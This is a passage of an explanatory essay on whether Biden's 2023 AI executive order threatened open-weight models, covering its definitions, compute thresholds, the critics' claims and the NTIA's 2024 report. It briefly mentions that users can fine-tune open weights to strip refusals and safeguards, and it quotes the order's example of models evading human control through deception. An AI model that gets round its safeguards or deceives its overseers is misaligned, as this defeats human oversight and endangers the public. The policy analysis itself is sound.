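# The fear that Biden's AI executive order would ban open-source models

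## What the executive order said about open models

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, did not ban any AI models. Only one section dealt with models that anyone can download, and in it Biden asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and write a report. The other provisions that could affect developers of these models either required companies to give the government information or called for advice from officials.

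The order covered subjects from weapons risks to visas, patents and veterans' healthcare, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Only about half a page of it deals with open models. Many investors and programmers were still alarmed, and some of them, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote to Biden in protest within days. Whether their alarm was justified depends on the order's wording and on what "open" means for an AI model.

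### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A trained model's weights are a long list of numbers that determine its output for any input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-4 on its own servers and sells access through a website and a programming interface. Meta, Mistral and others have posted the weights of some of their models on the internet, and these are called open-weight models.

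Many people call these models "open source", though the term often overstates how open they are. In software, it means that anyone may read the source code, change it and use it for any purpose. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that studied the subject under the order, treated openness as a matter of degree in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). A developer can publish or withhold weights, code, training data and documentation separately, and can attach a licence that limits what users may do. If the developer withholds only the training data, outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it.

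A developer also loses control of a model by releasing its weights. A company that serves a closed model can watch what users ask, close an account or withdraw the model. The NTIA explained that it can do none of this once it has published the weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, can delete the files, but people who already have them can pass them on. Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send each other pieces of a file and no single party can shut the exchange down. The NTIA acknowledged that takedown demands are more effective against very large models, because those tend to run in commercial data centres.

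Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Section 4.6 of the order gives "the removal of safeguards within the model" as its example of a security risk.

### Which models the definition took in

The main safety provisions concern the "dual-use foundation model", defined in section 3(k) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Such a model is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning it learns from raw data without human labels. It has at least tens of billions of parameters (essentially its weights) and works across a wide range of contexts. It also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons,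 automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control by deception. The order gives these only as examples, so other dangers could count too. A model can meet the definition even if the finished product has safeguards against such uses.

The definition doesn't say what counts as "easily", whether in price, skill or amount of data. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained the reason for the clause in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but modifying a finished one may cost a few hundred, and that can be enough to remove its refusals. This is a sound reason for having the clause, but the clause affects open models far more than closed ones. Only the developer, or a customer using whatever tuning service the developer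 offers, can modify a closed model, while anyone can modify an open one with any data they like. The clause covers few models if somebody has to show that a cheap modification yields a dangerous capability, but it covers nearly every large open model if somebody has to prove that no such modification exists, because nobody can.

The NTIA later read the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model loosely, and in passing it counted Mixtral 8x7B as one. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, uses about 13 billion of them for any one piece of text, and performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Yet the NTIA also wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave would-be weapons makers more help than the internet already did. That makes it hard to see how Mixtral met the definition's risk test, unless it was through the risk of cyberattacks or the mere possibility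 that the model could be modified. The agency seems to have gone largely by size, and it set the threshold low. It excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, though "tens of billions" would ordinarily suggest at least 20 billion.

### Reporting, licensing and banning

Falling under the definition carried no penalty, but section 4.2 attached reporting duties to it. The section gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Companies that were developing dual-use foundation models, or showed an intent to, had to describe their current and planned training runs and how they secured them. They also had to report who owned and held the weights, how the weights were protected physically and digitally, their safety measures, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers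 attack a model to find its flaws. Until official guidance on testing existed, those results had to include any on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. That rule applied to individuals and organisations of every kind, whereas the rule on reporting models named only companies. A university group or volunteer collective that trained an open model was therefore arguably not covered by the model-reporting rule.

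Under a reporting rule, a developer informs the government and can then proceed. Under licensing, it must wait for permission, which officials can refuse, and under a ban it cannot proceed at all. Section 4.2 is only a reporting rule, so a company could report a bad test result one day and publish the weights the next without breaking the order. Scharre pointed out at the time that companies needed no approval before deployment. He also noted that the order did not settle what would happen if officials judged a company's safety measures inadequate. A nervous developer might fear that this would lead to a licensing scheme, but the order did not contain one.

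### The threshold in numbers

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the general reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). Tim Fist, also at CNAS, estimated that a company would need to run around 50,000 of the best chips of 2023 for about 40 days to reach that threshold. Scharre reported that officials had chosen it to cover future models but not existing ones. Leaked information suggested that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

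Published figures for open models allow a direct check of their training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data: two to run the token through the model and four to work out how each weight should change. *xTrimoPGLM* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule for a protein model.

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

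Meta trained Llama 2 70B, its largest open model when Biden signed the order, on 2 trillion tokens. That took about 6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (2 × 10^12 tokens) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The reporting threshold, 10^26 operations, was about 120 times higher. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the threshold. That was probably the most computation used to train any open-weight model while the order was in force. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens before the order required a report.

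But the margin was shrinking, because by Scharre's figure the computation used to train large models was doubling roughly every ten months. At that rate, a fivefold gap closes in about two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that two publicly available models, open-weight or closed, had been trained with more than 10^26 operations as of April 2025, and it forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. If the order had survived with its threshold unchanged, reporting would have become routine for leading developers, and developers of the larger open models would probably have had to report too.

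### The lower threshold for biology

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data (DNA, RNA or proteins), the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Fist thought this made sense, because a narrow biology model offers a fairly direct route to harm. Someone can use a system built to find medicines to find harmful substances instead.

This was also where the order came closest to affecting open developers. The research institute Epoch AI compiled data on nearly a hundred such models for *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, and found that the vast majority came with free code and weights. More than a dozen were within a factor of ten of the threshold. One was clearly over it, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B, which Chen and colleagues built at Tsinghua University and the biotech company BioMap Research.

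| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Threshold | Multiple of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 10^26 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 0.38 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 6 |

Its developers released the weights while the order was in force. The upload at Hugging Face's *proteinglm-100b-int4* dates from about mid-2024 and consists of eleven weight files totalling some 50 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. A second Hugging Face page offered the same model by November 2024. The developers describe the family as "open-source" in Hugging Face's *ProteinGLM*, although the licence on the second page forbids commercial use. They released the largest model in compressed form, with the weights rounded to four bits each.

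This is a weaker test of the order than it looks. Training ended on 30 June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order, and section 4.2 covers companies that are developing a model or intend to. Jurisdiction is also unclear, because Epoch AI calls BioMap Research a Chinese company, while Chen and colleagues give it a California address. Commerce may never have had grounds to ask for a report. Even if it had received one, the order gave officials no power to stop the upload.

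The other very large biology models of the period do not add to the count. The largest version of ESM3, a protein model from June 2024, has 98 billion parameters and took more than 10^24 operations to train, but according to Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers openly released only a version with 1.4 billion parameters. Evo 2 took 2.25 × 10^24 operations, according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, but it came out in February 2025, after the order was revoked.

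The biology threshold poorly matched the models it was meant to cover. Epoch AI noted that a developer could train a general model with 10^25 operations on every known protein sequence, around 7 billion, without having to report it, because biology would make up only a minority of the data. ESM C 6B, a protein model whose weights are now open, took 2.37 × 10^23 operations to train, according to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*. That is more than twice the biology threshold, but with 6 billion parameters the model is too small to meet the definition in section 3(k). The order does not make clear which test takes precedence.

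### The wording that gave worry a foothold

Four passages in the order could lead a suspicious reader to think it threatened open models. One required companies to describe how they protected their model weights. A developer that had published its weights could only answer that it did not protect them, and the order attached no consequence to that answer. Still, whoever drafted the requirement thought of weights as something to protect.

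Commerce's power over the threshold was a more practical concern. Section 4.2(b) told the department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, but set no minimum threshold. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the initial number arbitrary and said a broad definition could burden small organisations with harmless models, while a narrow one could let dangerous models through. If Commerce had lowered the threshold to 10^25, Llama 3.1 405B would have crossed it, as would about 30 publicly available models by April 2025, according to estimates in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. At 10^23, Llama 2 70B would have crossed it too. A lower threshold would only have required more reports, though, and would not have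 let Commerce require licences.

Section 4.6 of the order dealt with open weights. It gave the NTIA 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult companies, academics and civil society and report to the president. The section cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks" from open weights. It asked for input on fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and on the benefits for research, including AI safety research. It also asked for "potential voluntary, regulatory, and international mechanisms" to manage the risks and maximise the benefits, and for "policy and regulatory recommendations" in the final report. Regulation was therefore an option from the start, but the order did not decide the study's outcome, and the NTIA eventually advised against restrictions for the time being.

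Section 4.4, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, came closest to what the critics feared but attracted less notice. It gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to tell the president which types of AI model might present such risks, and to make recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use of these models". Regulating publication could well mean deciding whether a model's weights may go online. This advice was due three months before the NTIA's. However, the request covered only models with weapons risks, and the recommendations would not have bound developers without a further law or rule.

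## How the warning spread

Many people who protested the order in November 2023 had been expecting restrictions for months. Two senators wanted to license models like GPT-4, a research institute had advised developers not to release some models, and the Commerce Department was considering export controls. Biden adopted none of these ideas in the order, but people who had followed the proposals had reason to suspect that restrictions would come later.

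### Proposals that came before the order

Meta released the code of LLaMA, a large language model, in February 2023, and the weights leaked a week later. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, condemned the release in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Ostrowski, 2024, *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software*).

The two senators published a framework for AI legislation that September. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report harmful incidents. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) said the plan would restrict work on such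 models to licensed companies. The framework was a blueprint for later bills and had no legal force.

The senators' licensing proposal would have been much harsher on open models than the order. A developer that has published its weights cannot see what users do with them, so it would struggle to report incidents. The proposal would also have required licenses for models like GPT-4, which probably fell well below the order's reporting threshold.

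Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), endorsed the senators' licensing regime in Senate testimony, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also argued for licensing. Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) reports that open-source developers saw Altman's position as a warning sign because they thought licensing would shut many of them out.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, went further in a paper on the risks of open models. *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, summarises that paper as advocating licences, liability and audits, and in some cases asking developers not to release models at all. Liability can work like a ban. If a developer must pay for whatever strangers do with its model, and cannot stop them, the only safe course is to keep the weights private.

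Controls on exporting model weights could also prevent open release without a domestic ban, because anyone who posts weights on a public website makes them available abroad. The Atlantic reported in October 2023 that the Commerce Department was weighing export controls for general-purpose AI, and Alan Estevez, the under secretary responsible for such controls, discussed the idea in December.

### The case for limits

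Supporters of limits started from the fact that nobody can undo a release. Many critics wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and believes that advanced systems may kill everyone, argued that this could not work for open models. Once the weights are public, he thought, somebody will do whatever a modified version of the model can do, and a law against it won't stop people who ignore laws. He also thought that regulating uses would be more intrusive than regulating training, since officials would have to check what people typed into every capable model, whereas only a few companies can afford the largest training runs.

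Mowshowitz concluded that a developer that releases a model also releases every version that others can make from it with little computation, so safety tests should cover modifications that use up to about 1% of the original training computation. If no open model above a certain level of ability could pass, then nobody should release one above that level. He accepted that this would be a ban, though he agreed that the models of 2023 were not dangerous enough to need it. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* also supported licences and controls against the unintended spread of advanced AI.

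Narayanan and colleagues doubted that limits of this kind could last. The cost of training a model to any given level of ability keeps falling, so more people can do it, and a licensing authority would need "increasingly draconian global surveillance" to find them all. They preferred to protect the potential targets of attacks. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers, and software firms can use AI to find security holes before attackers do. Mowshowitz wanted those defences too, but he did not think they would hold if enough people had unrestricted access to the most capable models.

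The two sides therefore disagreed about how long a government could keep a dangerous ability scarce. Even a delay of two or three years might justify limits if DNA suppliers and software firms used the time to prepare. Otherwise, the limits would achieve little. Neither side had evidence on this in 2023, and nobody had yet built the models they were arguing about.

### The first week

On 30 October, the day Biden signed the order, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies did not want to compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human ...". He added that lobbyists then used this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers, LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* reported. Many critics of the order would repeat his charge.

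Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which did not fit a conspiracy of big companies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Ng. He told Hinton that he and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, were unintentionally helping companies that wanted to protect their business by "banning open research, open-source code, and open-access models", Business Insider reported. LeCun was accusing companies, not describing the order.

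Ng had a point about the lobbying, since Microsoft and OpenAI had both asked for licensing. But this doesn't show that they invented the danger. Meta, LeCun's employer, also had an interest, because it was giving its models away.

Mozilla, the non-profit group behind the Firefox browser, published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* at almost the same time as the order. Mozilla had timed it for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at the start of November, and the statement does not mention the order. The signatories, eventually more than 1,800, accepted that open models carry risks but called it naive at best to think that only tight, proprietary control could protect society. They also warned that governments rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power. Ng and LeCun signed, as did Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Anjney Midha of a16z, a French minister and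 many academics. The signatories noted that they differed on how developers should release open models.

Some people online reacted much more strongly. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, added "Legalize math" to his X profile, and others talked of lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who collected these posts, thought some of the writers had not read the order. One critic apparently took the clause on protecting weights to rule out open release. Mowshowitz replied that a developer could comply by emailing the government to say that its protective measure was posting the weights on a torrent site.

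### The a16z letter

Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, announced the firm's letter to Biden on 3 November. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz signed it, along with LeCun, Mensch, the game programmer John Carmack and Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, also signed. He had already tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea", according to the Press Herald. The firm had a financial interest as well as a principled one. It had invested in Replit, and in December it led a funding round for Mistral.

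The signatories warned Biden about what the order might lead to, but did not claim that it had banned open models. McNamara (2023), who had signed, summarised the case in *Open Source AI* on the day of the announcement. He wrote that the order's broad definitions threatened to stifle open-source AI, where outsiders can find flaws that the makers of closed models may hide. He also argued that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead in innovation and weaken its military. The signatories also asked to keep talking with the administration.

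One of the letter's arguments was false. Safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, because even the developers usually can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. According to the letter, recent advances had resolved this problem, and this ensured the integrity of open-source models. In fact, researchers could explain small parts of some models, but nothing close to the whole of a large one. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter, and both he and Casado admitted the claim was wrong.

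The error matters because the security argument depended on it. In ordinary open-source software, many programmers can read the code and correct mistakes. Reading a model's weights does not reveal a hidden flaw in the same way. Open weights still help researchers, who can run experiments that a closed model's owner would not allow. But a researcher who finds a dangerous behaviour cannot force everyone who has a copy to install a corrected version.

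Casado repeated the claim to senators on 6 December in the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), for a forum on AI risk. He wrote that the industry had "now solved this problem". In a section headed "Prohibition of Open Source AI", he argued that prohibiting or inhibiting open-source AI would reduce security, entrench large companies and shut academics out of research. He did not identify anyone who had proposed a prohibition, and the statement does not mention Biden's order.

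### How others repeated it

News reports sometimes made the order sound stricter than it was. The Press Herald described it as a plan to develop "testing and approval guidelines" for AI models, although companies didn't need approval. In the same article Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". Casado argued that having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

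Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and a board partner at a16z, attacked the order in a long essay, *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, the week Biden signed it. He compared the order with the government's old restrictions on encryption. He thought officials might use the definition of a dual-use foundation model against open models and force their developers to defend themselves in court. This was a prediction about later enforcement, and it drew on real history. But his claim that "everything that exists already fits within these definitions" was wrong, because the definition excluded any model with fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

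The misreading about weights also appeared in print. The Soufan Center's *Tensions Between Transparency & Security in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing from a security research group, claimed that the order required developers to protect model weights, "effectively restricting" them from releasing dual-use models openly. Yet the briefing's previous paragraph had correctly explained that developers had to report how they secured the weights, which is quite different from being required to secure them.

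Horowitz renewed his criticism in early 2024, after meeting lawmakers and White House officials. He told Axios that parts of the order, including its approach to open source, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", meaning that established companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves. Axios also reported a concern that the order was the first step towards curbing open models. Horowitz partly blamed his own side for not joining the discussion earlier, and said that his firm was preparing to make election donations. By April, *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2024), on a University of Minnesota law journal's website, had cited the a16z letter in a warning about startups.

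### Ban, restrict or burden

These people were making different claims that readers could easily confuse. The table sorts the main ones by what each speaker feared and what they were talking about.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Fear | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Andrew Ng | Large firms spread fear to get laws that damage open source | Restriction | Lobbying |
| Soon afterwards | Yann LeCun | Safety advocates help firms that want to ban open models | Ban | Lobbying |
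| 3 November | a16z and co-signatories | Broad definitions could stifle open-source AI | Restriction | The order |
| Early November | Garry Tan | Only the largest firms can satisfy onerous rules | Burden | AI regulation generally |
| Mid-November | Andrew Ng | Governments should not outlaw open source | Ban | Governments generally |
| 6 December | Casado | Prohibiting open source would have grave consequences | Ban | No named proposal |
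| 15 December | The Soufan Center | A duty to protect weights effectively restricts release | Restriction | The order |
| Early 2024 | Ben Horowitz | The approach to open source is regulatory capture | Restriction and burden | The order |

None of these prominent critics said outright that the order banned open models. When they used the word "ban" or a synonym, they were talking about lobbyists or about governments in general. Ng came close in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter to his readers urging governments not to "outlaw open source software". But he did not name the order, and the reporting duties he called onerous were in the European Union's AI Act. He also described a US faction willing to slow down open source to keep it from the country's adversaries, which fits the reports about export controls.

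Someone who saw LeCun's remark about banning, Andreessen's slogan and the news of an executive order in the same week could easily have concluded that Biden had banned something. The critics are partly responsible for that impression, especially Casado, who warned senators about a prohibition without saying who wanted one.

### Checking the arguments against the order

Narayanan and colleagues published the first careful assessment of the order's effect on openness on 31 October, before the a16z letter. They did not favour restrictions, and Narayanan also signed the Mozilla statement. They sorted the policies that might affect openness into six groups and found provisions from five of them in the order. It had none from the sixth, licensing and liability, which they considered incompatible with openness. On balance they judged the order good news for people who favour open AI. Platformer's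 *Biden seeks to rein in AI* reported that the order sidestepped the question of open-source development.

Critics were right that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was loose, but no small firm was near the general reporting threshold. Tim Fist estimated that reaching it would take 50,000 chips running for 40 days, or 48 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of two dollars per chip-hour, one such training run would cost about $96 million. Mowshowitz asked critics which part of the reporting would be hard for a company that had already spent so much on computation, and the cost of a few reports is trivial by comparison.

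The burden argument was stronger for biology models, although the critics gave it little attention. The biology threshold was a thousand times lower, so by the same arithmetic a developer could reach it for around $96,000. A small company or a university spin-off could afford that, and might not have a lawyer to tell it whether it had to report.

Regulatory capture is harder to find in the order's text. The reporting duties fell on the richest developers, including the companies accused of writing them. Biden also told agencies to promote competition in AI and asked for a pilot of a national research resource to give academics access to computing power. Narayanan and colleagues thought both measures were good for openness, but considered the research support much too small. Horowitz could fairly argue that closed-model companies had better access to officials than his side did. That would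 explain how a biased rule might come about, but he would still need to show which part of the order was biased.

As for the request to keep talking, Biden had already ordered a public consultation on open weights.

The critics' concerns about the future were better founded. Narayanan and colleagues warned that the register of large training runs might become a "stepping stone" to licensing or liability, and that nobody knew whether the threshold would change. A commenter on Mowshowitz's survey pointed out that officials now had legal terms such as "model weights" and a way of measuring training runs, which would make later rules much easier to write. Mowshowitz, who supported the order, agreed that it laid groundwork for controlling computing power and hoped that it would lead to more. His view showed that some people did want limits, but he was not speaking for the administration, and the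 critics lacked evidence that Biden's officials had decided to impose them.

### The story as its tellers later told it

Andreessen gave a more dramatic version in late 2024, after he had backed Donald Trump for president. In podcast interviews, he said that at meetings that spring, Biden officials had told him the government would control AI through two or three large companies and investors should not bother funding AI startups. When he asked how anyone could control mathematics, he said, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again.

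If officials did talk like that, a16z had better reasons for alarm than anything in the order. But this is one participant's recollection of private meetings, told after an election in which he had taken sides, and the administration never adopted the policy he described. In July 2024, a couple of months after the meetings, the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being.

In later accounts, the firm treated the damage as a fact. In the podcast episode *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) looked back on "executive orders that chilled innovation" and on a time when people wrongly compared open-source AI to nuclear weapons. In the notes to another episode, a16z's *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), the firm accused Biden's team of having "played Manhattan Project with closed models" while Chinese developers took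 the lead in open ones. It also blamed the administration's policy for closing off American innovation.

A chilling effect on open releases is difficult to rule out, since nobody keeps a list of models that developers decided not to release, but the evidence from the time points against it. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, then its largest open model, nine months after Biden signed the order. OpenAI had stopped publishing the weights of its leading models years before the order. By July 2026, a16z had signed another open letter defending open-weight models, as AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* (2026) reported. This time it was worried about officials in the Trump administration.

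## The NTIA inquiry and its July 2024 report

The study of open weights that Biden had ordered was an early test of the fear that his order would lead to restrictions. The NTIA opened the study in February 2024 with a request for comment of more than forty questions, and gave the public until 27 March to reply. Some of the questions would have alarmed anyone who already expected limits. Officials asked how the government could reliably prevent a model's weights from becoming widely available, whether some people or organisations should not have access to them, and whether sites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail safety standards. But they also asked what open models contribute to competition, research and safety, and how long an open model usually takes to match a closed one. The last question became central to the agency's advice.

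In April the NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments. It also held two public events with policy and technology experts.

### What people told the agency

Two days before the deadline, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The signatories included Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the free-market R Street Institute and the National Fair Housing Alliance, groups that seldom agree on regulation. They argued that open models help small firms compete and let outsiders check AI systems for discrimination. They wanted officials to base any policy on evidence of the risks open models add, and to address those risks narrowly, for example by enforcing civil rights law.

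The signatories conceded more than a16z had. They accepted that openness can sometimes make risks worse, and did not claim that anyone had solved the black-box problem. They also worried about another part of the Commerce Department, the bureau that runs export controls. They asked Raimondo to consult the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science before deciding on any export controls.

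They warned that courts might find controls on publishing weights unconstitutional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Their other main precedent, *Bernstein*, was weaker because the court had withdrawn that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The First Amendment argument is also harder to make for weights than for source code, because nobody can read weights as programmers read a program.

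Commenters disagreed about what happens after a model is released. The Partnership on AI, which had also signed the joint letter, told the NTIA that a release cannot be undone and that a model is hard to monitor afterwards. GitHub, which hosts software code, pointed out that most things posted online stay obscure. It argued that weights become widely available only if people find and share them, so officials should watch how models spread.

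OpenAI argued for keeping models closed. It said that running ChatGPT on its own servers had helped it disrupt state-affiliated groups that were using it for cyber operations. The agency also inferred that hostile states might use closed models even when open ones are available, since these groups had done so.

According to the NTIA's summary, supporters of restrictions wanted to make biological weapons harder to build by limiting access to certain models trained on biological data. They also wanted to stop rival states from building on the most advanced American models. This was narrower than the senators' plan to license every model like GPT-4.

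### Measuring what openness adds

The agency judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing weights adds to that already posed by closed models and existing technology. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues had set out a framework for assessing this risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and Kapoor and the other signatories of the joint letter urged officials to use it.

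The NTIA counted a risk only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models or other technology, such as search engines. Future releases also had to add to the risk from open models already in circulation, since restrictions cannot undo their release. The agency applied the same conditions to benefits.

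In a hypothetical disinformation campaign with a budget of $100,000, $10,000 pays people to write posts and the rest pays for fake accounts and advertising. A closed model might cut the cost of writing to $1,000, and an open model to $500. The open model would save the propagandists $9,500 compared with human writers, but its marginal contribution is only the $500 it saves compared with the closed model, or half a percent of the budget.

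If the closed model's provider notices the campaign and closes its account, the propagandists must choose between human writers and the open model, so the open model saves them the full $9,500. The marginal risk of open models therefore depends partly on how well closed providers police their customers. Even the full $9,500 is less than a tenth of the budget, because most of the money goes on getting people to see the posts.

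*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* made the same comparison with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's closed image generator, and Photoshop. It quoted Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued in 2023 that the cost of creating disinformation is not what limits successful campaigns. The NTIA repeated this argument almost word for word and attributed it to "some researchers", so its agreement with the paper is not independent support. The agency called assessments of the risk mixed. It noted that more fake content might overwhelm the platforms that try to remove it, though some researchers doubted this.

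The agency found much clearer evidence of marginal risk in sexual abuse imagery. People were already using open image models to make realistic abuse material involving children, and fake nude pictures of real people, in quantities that threatened to overwhelm the police. Closed providers can more easily block such requests. But one of the main models involved, Stable Diffusion 1.5, had only 860 million parameters, less than a tenth of the agency's 10-billion cutoff, so restrictions on dual-use foundation models would not have applied to it.

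If each release is judged against earlier ones, ten releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot, because every new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. The NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another, but it did not explain how to count this accumulated risk.

### Restrict, monitor or promote

Of the three policies it weighed, the NTIA could have recommended restrictions, such as a ban on distributing some weights, export controls, or a staged release in which a developer widens access gradually. The agency accepted that restrictions might keep dangerous models from criminals and rival states. But it also expected them to slow safety research and drive talent and investment abroad, and it thought the risks would remain if other countries kept releasing models.

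At the other extreme, the government could accept openness or promote it, such as through subsidies and procurement rules. This would burden developers least, but officials would learn less about emerging dangers and have fewer ways to deal with them.

The agency chose a middle course, in which the government would monitor open models and prepare to act. Monitoring would require specialist staff, and it could burden small companies or expose trade secrets. The NTIA also admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. It preferred this course anyway because officials could gain expertise while the public kept the benefits of open models. A ban would also have prevented much of the research needed to judge whether it was justified.

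The NTIA wrote that the evidence was "not sufficient to definitively determine" either that restrictions were warranted or that they "will never be appropriate in the future". It put the burden of proof on restrictions, which it thought should require "significant evidence of risk". Given the same evidence, officials who worried more about irreversible mistakes could have advised developers to wait.

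### Collect, evaluate, act

The first of the recommendation's three steps was to collect evidence. The NTIA wanted the government to standardise tests, fund research, and require audits of some closed models where it had the legal authority. It also wanted criteria for which models should undergo testing before their developers release the weights. For each risk, officials would keep a list of warning signs, thresholds and possible responses.

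They would then evaluate the evidence, above all the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. Closed models would serve as an early warning, giving officials the length of the runway to respond. The agency also wanted better ways to identify risky models than counting parameters or computation. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, was too small to meet the order's definition, yet it beat Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

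Finally, the government would act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It could require a licence before release, let the public use a model only on the developer's servers, or order hosting sites to remove weights. The NTIA suggested that existing export law might give the government this power, but did not examine this in detail. It also recommended considering measures that don't restrict the model, such as controlling the materials needed to make a weapon.

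An appendix illustrated how this might work for weapons. Its two warning signs were how much training a person would need to build a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could get the materials. The table shows where the agency listed restricting models, both open and closed, as a possible response.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
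|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The NTIA's table lists restrictions in eleven of its sixteen cases. The agency stressed that the table was only a template and that experts would have to set the real thresholds. Still, it described circumstances in which the government might limit open weights, so critics of the order were right to think that officials were keeping that option. The table did not cover the models available in July 2024, because the NTIA did not see them as giving weapons makers extra help.

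### Evidence that may come too late

Alan Davidson, who headed the NTIA, called its conclusions a "balanced view". Advocates of open models welcomed them because the agency had advised against restrictions for the time being and had suggested subsidies. Others thought the advice was too permissive, and their best argument came from the agency itself.

Researchers mostly study models that are already public. The NTIA therefore conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction "might arise only after" a model with the dangerous ability had been released. If that model was open, the restriction would come too late. The agency proposed testing closed models first. This works only if closed models stay ahead of open ones, officials get to test them, and the government can act before open models catch up. It works less well if someone adds a dangerous ability to an open model by training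 it on specialised data, because closed models may not have shown that ability beforehand.

Biden allowed 270 days, about nine months, just for the inquiry to produce a study with recommendations. Any restriction would have needed more time for drafting and probably for lawsuits.

### What became of the monitoring

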